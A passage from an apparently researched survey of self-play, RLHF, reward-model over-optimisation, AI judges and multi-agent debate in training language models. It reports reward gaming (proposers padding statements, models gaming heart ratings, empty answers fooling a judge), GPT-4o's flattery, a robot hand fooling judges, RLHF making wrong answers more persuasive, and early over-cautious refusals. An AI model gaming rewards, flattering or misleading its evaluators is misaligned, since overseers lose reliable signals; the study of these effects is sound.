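Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran such a test with mathematical proofs in Lean, the language that AlphaProof used. They started with 5,000 problems that a computer had translated into Lean, and removed those that another language model judged impossible because of translation errors, which left 3,323. They wanted to solve as many of these as possible in one long run, using a 7-billion-parameter model already trained extensively in Lean.

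Copies of this model took on three roles. For every target that the solver hadn't yet solved, the proposer wrote a related but easier problem. The solver tried each target and each new problem eight times. A guide then judged whether the new problem was relevant to its target and clearly stated. The proposer's reward was

r = r_solve × r_guide

where r_guide is the guide's score, between 0 and 1. As in Absolute Zero, r_solve is 1 minus the solver's success rate, and it is zero if the solver never succeeds. It is also zero for the easiest 30 percent of the new problems. If the solver succeeds in a quarter of its attempts and the guide gives a score of 0.8, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6. Because the two parts multiply, a problem of ideal difficulty earns almost nothing if the guide rates it as useless.

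Bailey and colleagues counted a target as solved once the solver had proved it at any point in training. To estimate where progress would end, they fitted the same kind of curve that Khatri and colleagues used for ordinary reinforcement learning. Self-play's projected ceiling was about 7 percent higher than the ceiling of the best method trained only on the targets. Self-play passed that method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

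The ordinary method never solved 1,346 of the targets. The self-play system solved almost a tenth of these after 8 million attempted proofs. The ordinary method stopped at 4 million, so the extra attempts could explain part of the difference. But the self-play system made steady progress on these targets from the start, as one would expect if the easier problems served as stepping stones. The solver also trained on more of the problems written for a target as it got closer to solving that target.

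After 200 rounds, the small model had also solved more targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters, but the comparison was uneven. The small model had trained on the targets and tried each about 1,600 times, while the large model had four attempts at each.

### Removing the guide, the targets and the training

Without the guide, the projected ceiling fell from 67.1 to 65.5 percent of the targets. This drop is only a little larger than the uncertainty, since the ceiling varied by 1.1 percent when the researchers refitted the curve after dropping half of the data points. The problems changed much more. Fewer than 10 percent of the original problems had a conclusion of the form "A or B", but without the guide, over 80 percent of the new ones did, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long.

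These proposers were gaming the reward. To prove "A or B or C", the solver only has to prove one of the three, so a proposer can make a statement long and awkward while keeping it solvable. The proposers produced more problems that the solver could train on, but the solver proved fewer targets. Lean had checked every proof, so false answers did not cause the worse result.

The targets mattered more than the guide. Bailey and colleagues also tried a proposer that had neither and was rewarded only for difficulty. It wrote many problems that were hard for the solver, but the system did no better than training on the targets alone. A proposer with the targets but no guide did much better. New problems therefore have to move the solver toward a goal as well as be the right difficulty, and here the goal came from a list of problems that people had originally written.

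In a further experiment, the proposer saw the targets but received no training. This frozen proposer helped at first, but the solver gradually mastered the kinds of problem it could write, and fewer and fewer of them were useful. The system still finished ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no proposer, but behind even the version without a guide. So a proposer that changes has an advantage over a fixed one in a long run.

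The solver can also cause self-play to fail. When it was trained with another common form of reinforcement learning, its answers quickly became nearly identical from one attempt to the next. It then solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer received no reward in either case, so it stopped improving, and the highest performance reached was essentially the same as without self-play.

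The guide was a copy of the original model, but people helped shape its judgement. Bailey and colleagues read the problems from a long trial run, looked for flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to give flawed problems lower scores. They also trained it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to give its scores in the right format. The guide then stayed fixed, and Bailey and colleagues expect that it would also need to learn for the method to reach the hardest problems.

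These experiments support the idea that a model needs a partner that adapts, but the partner doesn't have to come from outside, since the proposer and solver began as the same model. The proposer also didn't have to be much of an adversary, because its task was to write an easier problem that would help the solver.

### Questions for a search engine

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with a model that answers questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. The proposer starts with an answer from an existing collection, searches for facts about it, then writes a question that should lead to that answer. The solver has to find the answer by searching, without seeing what the proposer found. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate.

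Unlike the rule in Absolute Zero, this one gives the proposer the full reward when the solver always fails, so the proposer could earn it by writing questions that have no correct answer. Lu and colleagues therefore test each question by giving the solver the documents that the proposer found, and use the question only if the solver can answer it from them.

A flawed question can still pass this test. A proposer that had read five biographies could ask who was born earliest, which has a clear answer only for someone who has those five biographies. Mixing in four unrelated documents made such questions fail the test more often. Removing the test altogether lowered the average score on simple factual questions from 60.0 to 49.5 percent, and on questions that need several facts from 41.6 to 36.7 percent. Lu and colleagues describe the game as both competition and cooperation, because the proposer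 has to defeat the solver with a question the solver could answer if it had the right documents.

They then trained one role at a time. The table shows the average over seven sets of questions.

| Training | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 41.5 |
| Proposer only | 41.7 |
| Solver only | 44.2 |
| Both | 49.5 |

When the proposer was fixed, the solver soon answered about 90 percent of its questions, but the solver's scores on two outside tests rose and then fell. When both the proposer and the solver learned, the solver's success rate on the proposer's questions rose and later dipped because the questions got harder, while its scores on the outside tests kept improving.

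Some of this advantage may come from extra practice, because one model plays both roles and training the proposer also gives the solver practice in searching. Training the proposer alone raised the score on one set of simple questions from 44.2 to 52.4 percent, although the score on a harder set fell from 51.2 to 32.0. But the gains from training each role alone add up to 2.9 points, compared with 8.0 when both roles learned, so extra practice is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

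Ready-made questions also worked better than self-set ones. Search-R1, a model of about the same size that other researchers trained on ready-made questions, scored 53.9 percent without any self-play. Adding self-play raised its score to 55.7 percent. An adaptive proposer was useful here as an addition to human questions, but the case for using it to replace them is much weaker.

### Starting from random weights

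All of these systems began with a model that had learned from human writing. Cowsik and colleagues instead started with two small networks with random parameters, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a very simple language, built on eight basic instructions, in which every possible string of instructions runs. Each program produces a sequence of bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text, images and sound, and the learner is trained to predict the next byte.

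The generator needs a reward, and difficulty would be a bad one. A program can make its output as hard to predict as it likes by adding random bytes, which would teach the learner nothing. (Wang and colleagues' measure of new information has the same weakness.) Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program if learning from it would continue what the learner has been doing successfully. In simplified form, the reward is

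r = |g · Δ|

Here g is the gradient for the program's output, the direction in which that output would push the learner's parameters. Δ is the change in the parameters over the second half of training so far, with each parameter weighted according to the size of its training steps. If the learner has already mastered the pattern, g is close to zero. If the output is random, g points in a direction unrelated to Δ. The reward is small in both cases, and large for patterns that the learner hasn't mastered but that build on what it has learned so far.

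The generator is more like another agent than a model that only switches roles is, because it is a separate network and it changes the problems the learner faces. It is not the learner's opponent, however, since it isn't rewarded for the learner's failure in itself.

The researchers tested the learner on real data that neither network had trained on, including text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Its predictions improved steadily with computation, following the curve

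L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the prediction error, C the amount of computation, and E the level at which the error would stop falling. A and α are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each kind of data. Except for DNA, the values of α were broadly similar, and they were comparable to those for models trained directly on real data. This means that the remaining error shrank at a similar rate, but towards a higher floor.

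Cowsik and colleagues tested whether the generator's learning mattered by replacing the generator with programs drawn at random from the same language. The learner then improved much more slowly. Most random programs do nothing interesting. The researchers searched 164 million of them for five kinds of mathematical sequence and found only the simplest kind, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The trained generator had produced 1, 3, 9, 27 by round 256 and the Fibonacci sequence by round 512.

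They also checked whether the generator kept improving. They collected programs from different stages of its training and used each collection to train a new learner from scratch. Learners trained on collections that included later programs were better at predicting text, sound and images. These learners didn't interact with the generator, so the improvement came from the programs themselves. Once the generator has found good programs, another learner can benefit from them without a partner.

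A fixed source of data can also do better than self-play on some kinds of data if people design it well. Cowsik and colleagues trained other learners on sequences from artificial grammars, whose nested structure resembles that of language. These learners predicted text and computer code better than the self-play learners did, but did worse on images, music and speech. The adaptive generator was therefore more useful when nobody had specified in advance which patterns would matter.

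The experiment is a long way from showing that a large model could learn this way. None of the networks had more than 25 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of the other models in these experiments. The training itself used no real data, but the researchers used results on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data per step. They also chose the reward after trying several others on a small scale.

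More computation also can't supply facts that could have been otherwise. However many programs the learner has seen, it can't predict that the capital of Australia is Canberra unless the passage has already mentioned it.

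## What does human feedback add, and when does it go stale?

A model also can't work out by computation alone what people want from a summary or an essay, and no program can check this the way Python checks a calculation. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model on their choices. Of the common training methods, this one depends most directly on other agents, because the people are separate from the model and often judge its answers differently than it would.

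### From comparisons to a reward

A learner may need millions of attempts, and people can't score them all. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which behaviour people would prefer. While a learner practised controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari video game, people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and picked the clip they preferred. The reward model trained on all the choices so far, and the learner trained to get a high score from the reward model. People judged less than 1 percent of what the learner did.

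With language models, developers usually first have people compare pairs of answers to the same request, then train the reward model on those comparisons, and finally train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

The reward model gives each answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

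P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with one unit of score worth about 174 rating points. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Training reduces the error −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the error is 0.31, and the gradient step moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the person picks B, the error is 1.31, and the step pushes the scores towards each other almost three times as hard.

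The language model then trains to increase

r(y) − λ · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the current model writes it, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model would have written it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the current model's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, D, which measures how far the model has moved from its start. If the model gives each of its answers ten times the probability it had at the start, D is ln 10, or about 2.3.

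The penalty can be very weak. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set λ to 0.001, and D typically stayed below 100. The penalty, λ times D, was therefore typically less than 0.1. A score difference of 0.1 raises the chance of being preferred from 50 to about 52.5 percent. They suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

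### Collecting all the judgements first

Christiano and colleagues also ran the most direct early test of whether feedback has to continue. Their normal method collected comparisons throughout training. In the ablation, they collected all the comparisons at the start, then trained the learner against a fixed reward model. Both versions used 700 comparisons for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game, so they differed mainly in when the comparisons were collected.

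The version with early feedback did poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This probably happened because a beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the reward model learned from early clips with plenty of lost points and hardly any won ones.

In these tests, a program made the comparisons by looking up each clip's true score. The result is good evidence that feedback has to keep up with the learner, but not that it has to come from a person. The tests are also an extreme case, since the learners started from random behaviour and ended up doing things that no early clip contained. A language model can already write passable answers before anyone compares them, so comparisons of its early answers should stay useful for longer.

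### Higher scores for worse answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how long reward models stay useful. Using human judges would have required too many comparisons, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then selected answers that a small reward model scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and tracked how the gold score changed.

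The simplest way to do this is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This moves the answers away from the starting model by D = ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of D, the average gold score followed

R = d(a − b·d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b), and then falls. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

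The table shows an illustration with invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance from the start (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this case of over-optimisation, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 10, even though the small reward model's own score would have kept rising as the number of answers grew.

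One of Gao and colleagues' examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was a sponge. The best of 100 described a tornado, which the small reward model scored much higher and the gold model much lower. (Single questions don't follow the average curve neatly, and the gold score recovered later.)

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold scores. Four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times made no difference. The penalty for moving away from the starting point didn't help either. It had the same effect as stopping training early.

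A more recent result puts a limit on what a fixed stock of comparisons can achieve. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best attainable performance grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the model may move from its start, measured as a KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no benefit. More comparisons raise the limit, but extremely slowly. Taken literally, doubling the best performance requires log M to be four times as large, which would mean going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

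Leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Some methods adjust the language model directly so that it gives preferred answers a higher probability relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimise too, along a curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

R = d(a − b ln d)

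### Why a fixed reward model loses its value

A reward model can be wrong in two ways, and only one explains why the gold score falls. Suppose its score is the true quality of an answer plus random noise, and that both vary equally from answer to answer. An answer that scores 2 points above average will then typically be only 1 point better than average, because noise accounts for half of its lead. Quality therefore rises more slowly than the score, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so random noise does not explain the fall.

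For the gold score to fall, the reward model's errors have to get worse as training changes the language model. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better among the ones people compared, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. The language model then writes longer and longer answers, until they are longer than any that people compared and the rule no longer holds.

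Bai and colleagues detected this drift by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one of the two. The reward models agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the one used for training scored the answers higher than the other did, because the language model had begun to exploit its quirks. This test does not detect errors that both reward models share.

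*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed more directly that a fixed reward model became less accurate as the language model's answers moved away from those in the original comparisons. But accuracy can also fall without staleness, because good answers are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues' final reward model, which had trained on all of their data, correctly judged 74 percent of comparisons between their early models' answers but only 67 percent of those between their latest models' answers.

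### Fresh judgements in rounds

The obvious remedy is to have people compare the improved model's answers, retrain the reward model, and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve in reinforcement learning if a and b stay the same in every round. Splitting the distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, changes the final score to

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

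The gain of k rounds over a single round is b·d·ln k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Fresh rounds counteract the errors that grow with distance, represented by b, but don't remove the noise that lowers a.

Bai and colleagues tried this with real people and a 52-billion-parameter model. Roughly every week, they retrained the reward model and the language model, then had crowdworkers talk to the new version and compare its answers. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so they used several versions at once to get a wide range of answers to compare.

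To test whether freshness mattered, the researchers trained two language models that differed only in their comparisons, using about 44,000 for each. The first model's comparisons all involved answers from early models. The second model's were split evenly among answers from early models, answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from the weekly versions. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

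This is strong evidence that people's judgements are more useful when the answers being judged are better. It is weaker evidence about whether feedback must continue during training, because both models trained against a reward model that stayed fixed throughout. It also doesn't show how much the weekly versions and the picked answers each contributed.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, describes working in rounds as effective but slow and expensive. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) therefore simulated human feedback with a large reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done. Over-optimisation became milder from round to round, but each round also improved the model less than the one before, roughly as one would expect from a gain that grows with ln k.

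### Fresh answers without fresh judgements

Some of the benefit of fresh feedback requires no further human work. Tang and colleagues compared two ways of training a language model from the same fixed set of comparisons. In the "offline" method, the language model learned directly from the stored pairs of answers. In the "online" method, a reward model learned from the stored pairs, then judged new pairs that the language model kept writing. On all four datasets, the online method reached a higher peak before over-optimisation set in.

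They then saved every pair that the online method had produced, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new model on them offline. This model was trained on the same answers and judgements in a different order, but on most of the datasets it did little better than the ordinary offline method. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. It seems that a model learns most from judgements on answers like the ones it currently writes, and less from judgements on answers it would have written much earlier or later. However, with a training method that simply imitated the preferred answer in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as fresh data.

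The result is puzzling because, by the data processing inequality, the new pairs can't contain any information about what people want that wasn't in the stored comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that, under idealised conditions, the two methods should produce the same model. Yet when they trained models to summarise posts from an internet forum, the online method performed much better, even with the same data, starting model and training algorithm.

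Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a few thousand comparisons train a reward model more reliably than they train a language model to write. Once the reward model has learned a simple rule that fits people's choices, the language model only has to search among ways of writing that score well under that rule, while the offline method has to search among all ways of writing.

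If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When summaries were only two words long, the online method gained at most about 1 percentage point. In the second test, they scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a particular reference summary. A judge then needs to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The online method gained nothing in this test, although the model had not reached its limit, since further offline training still raised the score slightly.

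These correct predictions make Swamy and colleagues' account more convincing than the idea that fresh answers are valuable in themselves. But they tested it only on summaries, and two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement even if the account is wrong. On either account, a learner gets more from a fixed set of human judgements if it keeps practising against them. Practice can't stop the reward model from going stale, though, and the online method eventually over-optimised too.

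### When people try to break the model

Half of Bai and colleagues' project used people as adversaries. Crowdworkers tried to get the model to help with a crime or use abusive language, and at each step they continued the conversation from the more harmful of two answers. This exposed weaknesses that friendly users would seldom have found. Models trained only to be helpful were much easier to provoke.

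But the comparisons mostly taught the model what to avoid, because each conversation continued from the worse answer and the data therefore contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to someone with bad intentions. Early versions of the model overreacted to any sensitive subject in the same way, such as by telling users to seek therapy at the slightest sign of distress. The researchers got better results by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to have crowdworkers pick the best answer instead.

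### Users and AI judges

Crowdworkers are expensive, but a popular chatbot gets reactions from its users for free. In 2025, Eric Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict which answers users would mark with a heart, and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the new model received 28 percent more hearts. However, optimizing more strongly for hearts led the model to game the reward.

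In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The feedback was fresh and came from a huge number of people, but it still led the model in the wrong direction because it measured whether users were pleased, and OpenAI also wanted honest answers.

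Another way to save money is to replace people with a model. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, couldn't afford live human feedback, so they trained a reward model on public collections of comparisons and had it judge each new round of answers. Their language model matched the best results then available with open data. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google had an existing language model make the comparisons too. People preferred summaries from the model trained this way to the starting model's 71 percent of the time, against 73 percent for a model trained on human comparisons. When people compared the two trained models directly, they showed no clear preference.

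The AI judge can be the learner itself. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta had a model write answers, grade them and train on the grades. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 10 to 20 percent. But another language model picked the winners, and the answers more than doubled in length, so the gain may partly reflect a bias toward long answers that both judges shared.

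An AI judge that doesn't change can go stale just as a reward model does. In 2025, Yulai Zhao and colleagues described a training run in which a language model judged whether answers matched a reference solution. The learner's answers shrank to empty openings such as "Thought process:", and the judge accepted them as correct. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model judged its own open-ended answers. To try to prevent such failures, the company kept updating K2 as a judge with results from tasks that a program could check. It is unclear how much the updating contributed.

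These results suggest that the judge doesn't have to be human, at least for tasks where an AI judge can already predict what people like. It learned to do this from human writing and often from earlier human comparisons, so the standard still came from people. If their tastes change, or the model starts producing something unlike anything they have judged, the AI judge has no way to check its judgments against theirs.

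### Does it add ability?

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, human feedback led to new abilities. A simulated one-legged robot started from random movements and learned to do backflips in a row after a person had compared 900 pairs of clips, which took less than an hour. Nobody had demonstrated a backflip or written a reward for it. The 900 choices contain at most 900 bits of information, far too little to specify every movement. The person supplied the goal, and the robot acquired the skill by practising in the simulator.

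Language models start with much more ability, and human feedback seems to add much less to it. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI tested the model on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, and the average score was 73.7 percent before training on human feedback and 74.0 percent after. Bai and colleagues found that such training improved their larger models on most standard tests but made their smaller ones worse.

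They also used comparisons of ordinary conversations, with hardly any code in them, to train models that specialised in programming. The largest model then solved slightly more programming problems, whether it had one attempt or a hundred. The gain at a hundred attempts probably came from ability the model already had rather than new ability, because showing the original model a couple of worked examples in its instructions raised its score slightly more than the training did.

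Bai and colleagues suggest a reason to expect this. For much of training, the reward grew in proportion to d, the square root of the model's divergence from its starting point. Reward grows this way when a model makes small adjustments to the probabilities of things it already does, and selecting the best of several answers from the starting model gives a similar curve. Their explanation is a conjecture, and it leaves open what happens in longer training, which is also at issue in the dispute over whether automatically checked rewards create new ability.

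For language models, human feedback mostly determines which existing abilities they use. That can matter a great deal to users. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

### When people can't judge the work

All of this assumes that people can tell which answer is better. Yang and colleagues suggest that human feedback may become uninformative as models approach or exceed human ability in a subject. If a person picks the better of two equally likely candidates with probability q, the choice provides 1 − H(q) bits of information, where H is the same function as for the result of a game. A judge who is right 75 percent of the time provides 0.19 bits per comparison, while one who is right 55 percent of the time provides 0.007 and would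 need about 26 times as many comparisons to provide the same information.

If the mistakes were random, they would cancel out over enough judgements, though collecting those would be expensive. Shared mistakes don't cancel out, as the vote among chess players showed. In an early experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to the people judging to have grasped the ball. More judgements from the same camera angle would have reinforced the trick.

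Language models can learn the same kind of trick. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people only a few minutes to check each of a model's answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. Training on human feedback made the model no more accurate, but people approved of its answers more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. People with more time might have caught more errors, but anyone checking work beyond their own ability has much the same difficulty catching errors as someone in a hurry.

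A reward model picks up such weaknesses and adds its own. On a question about how American presidential elections work, Bai and colleagues' reward model strongly preferred a fluent answer with the wrong number of electors to one that admitted not knowing. Even Gao and colleagues' gold model was an imperfect stand-in for people, scoring the sponge below a pothole as an answer to the riddle. Their curves measure how far a reward model departs from the judge it learned from, so they don't capture the further harm when that judge is wrong.

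A learner can sometimes do better than a weak judge. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on error-prone labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a method that let GPT-4 disagree with the labels when it was confident, it typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. GPT-4 already knew a lot about these tasks, so even poor labels were enough to indicate what the researchers wanted. But it still performed well below what it could do with correct labels, and the method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model.

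## Do several models criticising one another improve more than one?

When people can't judge a model's work, other models might be able to criticise it. Criticism can improve the model's current answer, and using it in training can improve later answers too. An ordinary debate between language models changes only the text they read, not their parameters, so they are no better prepared for the next question.

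### How a debate works

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of one model answer a question separately. Each copy then read the others' answers and wrote a new one, and could repeat this step for several rounds. One example asked how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. The other made an algebra mistake and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, it changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

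Three copies of a ChatGPT model debating for two rounds solved 85 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A single copy solved 77 percent, and a majority vote among separate answers solved 81 percent. On sums with six numbers, debate scored 82 percent, a single copy 67 percent and the vote 69 percent. The margins of error were between two and five points, so debate clearly beat voting only on the sums.

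Du and colleagues also found that debate sometimes reached the right answer even when every copy started with a wrong one. The copies tended to accept one another's answers too readily, and instructions that made them less likely to do so led to longer debates and better answers.

### Giving one model the same computation

A debate takes much more computation than a single answer, so a fair test gives the single model the same amount. The simplest way to use it is to have the model answer many times separately and take the most common answer, which requires no second agent. Jie Huang and colleagues made this comparison in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and grade-school mathematics. A debate that produced nine answers per problem was right 83.0 percent of the time, while a vote among nine separate answers was right 88.2 percent.

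Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two methods on seven sets of questions, including ones on arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. They used five copies of a model and ended each debate with a vote. The table shows average scores in percent for the version in which every copy reads all the others.

| Method | Answers written per question | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
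|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 5 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate | 15 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds of debate | 30 | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Voting scored higher than debate while using a third as many answers, and longer debates did worse than short ones. But for Qwen, voting's lead came entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99 percent and two rounds of debate scored 76. On the other six test sets, two rounds of debate averaged 73.4 percent and voting averaged 73.2. For Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. Debate isn't always worse than voting, but it seldom justifies the extra answers it requires.

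Some of the early enthusiasm for debate may have come from scoring errors, because the program that extracts the final number from each response can miss a correct answer. Choi and colleagues found that debate scored 75 percent on grade-school mathematics, against 67 percent for the vote, when they used the program from Du's experiments. The vote came out ahead, with 94 percent to debate's 89, when they told the models to write the final answer in a fixed format.

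The researchers also gave the copies different roles, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. On medical questions, debate among these roles scored 84.2 percent and a vote among them scored 82.4 percent. In mathematics, voting still scored much higher than debate. One model played all the roles, with different instructions for each, so these results provide little evidence about debate between models that know different things.

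### Why debate may leave the average unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model of debate. Each agent holds some points for every possible answer, and gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's points. After each round, the agent adds one point to an answer for each time it read that answer, counting its own response.

Suppose the right answer starts with 3 points and a wrong one with 2, so each of five identical agents is right with probability 0.6. If c of their five answers are right, every agent's new probability of being right is (3 + c)/10. On average c is 3, which gives 0.6 again. In general, if an agent starts with S points in total and reads n answers, its expected probability after the round is

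(S·p + n·p) / (S + n) = p

where p is the probability before the round. A single debate can still go either way. Four right answers raise the probability to 0.7, and one right answer lowers it to 0.4. Debates that turn wrong answers into right ones, like those in Du's experiments, are therefore compatible with the theorem as long as other debates do the opposite.

In this example, a vote among the five agents' original answers is right 68.3 percent of the time, but one round of debate lowers this to 66.7 percent. By then all five have read the same answers, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes, and the vote corrects fewer of them.

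The theorem requires that the answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. This holds for identical copies that all read one another. The condition can fail when each copy reads only its neighbours, or when the agents differ in ability, since a weak model gains by reading a strong one. If agents of differing ability all read one another and start with the same number of points, the average belief of the whole group still stays the same in the mathematical model.

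A more questionable assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. In a real debate, a correct solution may be more convincing than a mistaken one, in which case debate should help. The measurements fit the theorem only roughly. Individual Llama agents improved from 63 to 70 percent in arithmetic between the first and second rounds, while Qwen agents fell from 49 to 40 percent in formal logic over five rounds. On most of the other tests, Qwen's average barely changed.

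Choi and colleagues tested what debate could achieve with a reliable signal by looking up the correct answers and stopping any agent that had found one from changing it. This raised Qwen's formal logic score after five rounds from 50 to 68 percent. The method isn't usable in practice, because someone who knows the answers doesn't need the debate, but a proof checker or a set of code tests could provide the same signal. They also let agents keep any answer that matched the majority, which raised the average over all seven sets to about 76 percent, still just below a plain vote.

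### Can a model correct itself?

The theorem also implies that an agent that reads only its own previous answer will keep the same expected accuracy, however often it reconsiders. Huang and colleagues found that real models could do worse. They asked GPT-4 to look for errors in its solutions to grade-school maths problems and revise them, without saying which solutions were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one revision and to 89.0 after two. When they used the correct answers to stop GPT-3.5 from revising solutions that were already right, its accuracy rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. The models could sometimes correct errors, but they couldn't reliably detect them.

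Researchers still cite this finding, and in their 2026 review, Zhang and colleagues add that models often fail to fix a mistake even when someone points out where it is. But Huang and colleagues tested models that had not been specifically trained to revise their work, and such training can help. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to teach a Gemini model to correct its own mathematics. Before training, the model's second attempts were 11.2 percentage points less accurate than its first attempts, but after training they were 4.4 points more accurate.

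The trained model revised its answers without outside help, but its training rewards had come from an answer key. DeepSeek's R1-Zero likewise learned to check its work by training on automatically marked problems. So the 2023 result no longer describes what every model can do alone when answering. It is still consistent with the view that a model needs some outside signal to learn which revisions are improvements.

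### Training copies to be different

A debate can produce a lasting gain if the models train on what they wrote in it. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) started with three copies of a model and 500 problems without an answer key. The copies debated each problem, and the majority's final answer served as the key. Each copy then trained only on its own initial solutions that had reached the majority answer. Three more copies served as critics, which read the solutions and wrote improved ones. The critics trained on their own past contributions, including cases where an early answer was wrong and the final one was right.

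For comparison, the researchers trained a single model on the solutions that matched the majority and had copies of it debate. On competition mathematics, this model stopped improving after one round of training and then got worse. The separately trained copies kept improving for all five rounds. A group of Phi-3 models rose from 58.8 percent after one round to 66.0 percent after five, and a group of Mistral models rose from 22.5 to 28.2 percent.

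After one round, the separately trained Phi-3 group was 2 points ahead of the single trained model, within the margin of error. The case for training copies separately therefore depends on the later rounds. By then, the single model was giving very similar solutions each time, while the separate copies still solved problems in different ways. Making the single model choose its words more randomly did not close the gap. In a test with Llama 3, copies that were each given a name and a role in their instructions scored 50.8 percent, about the same as in ordinary debate, while copies trained separately for one round scored 57.4 percent.

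Criticism wasn't essential to the gain. Subramaniam and colleagues also tested copies of GPT-3.5 that combined their solutions instead of criticising them, and these copies still benefited from working together. Separate training raised the group's score from 53.6 to 56.4 percent, compared with a rise from 55.7 to 60.6 percent with debate. The margins of error are too large to say how much criticism added.

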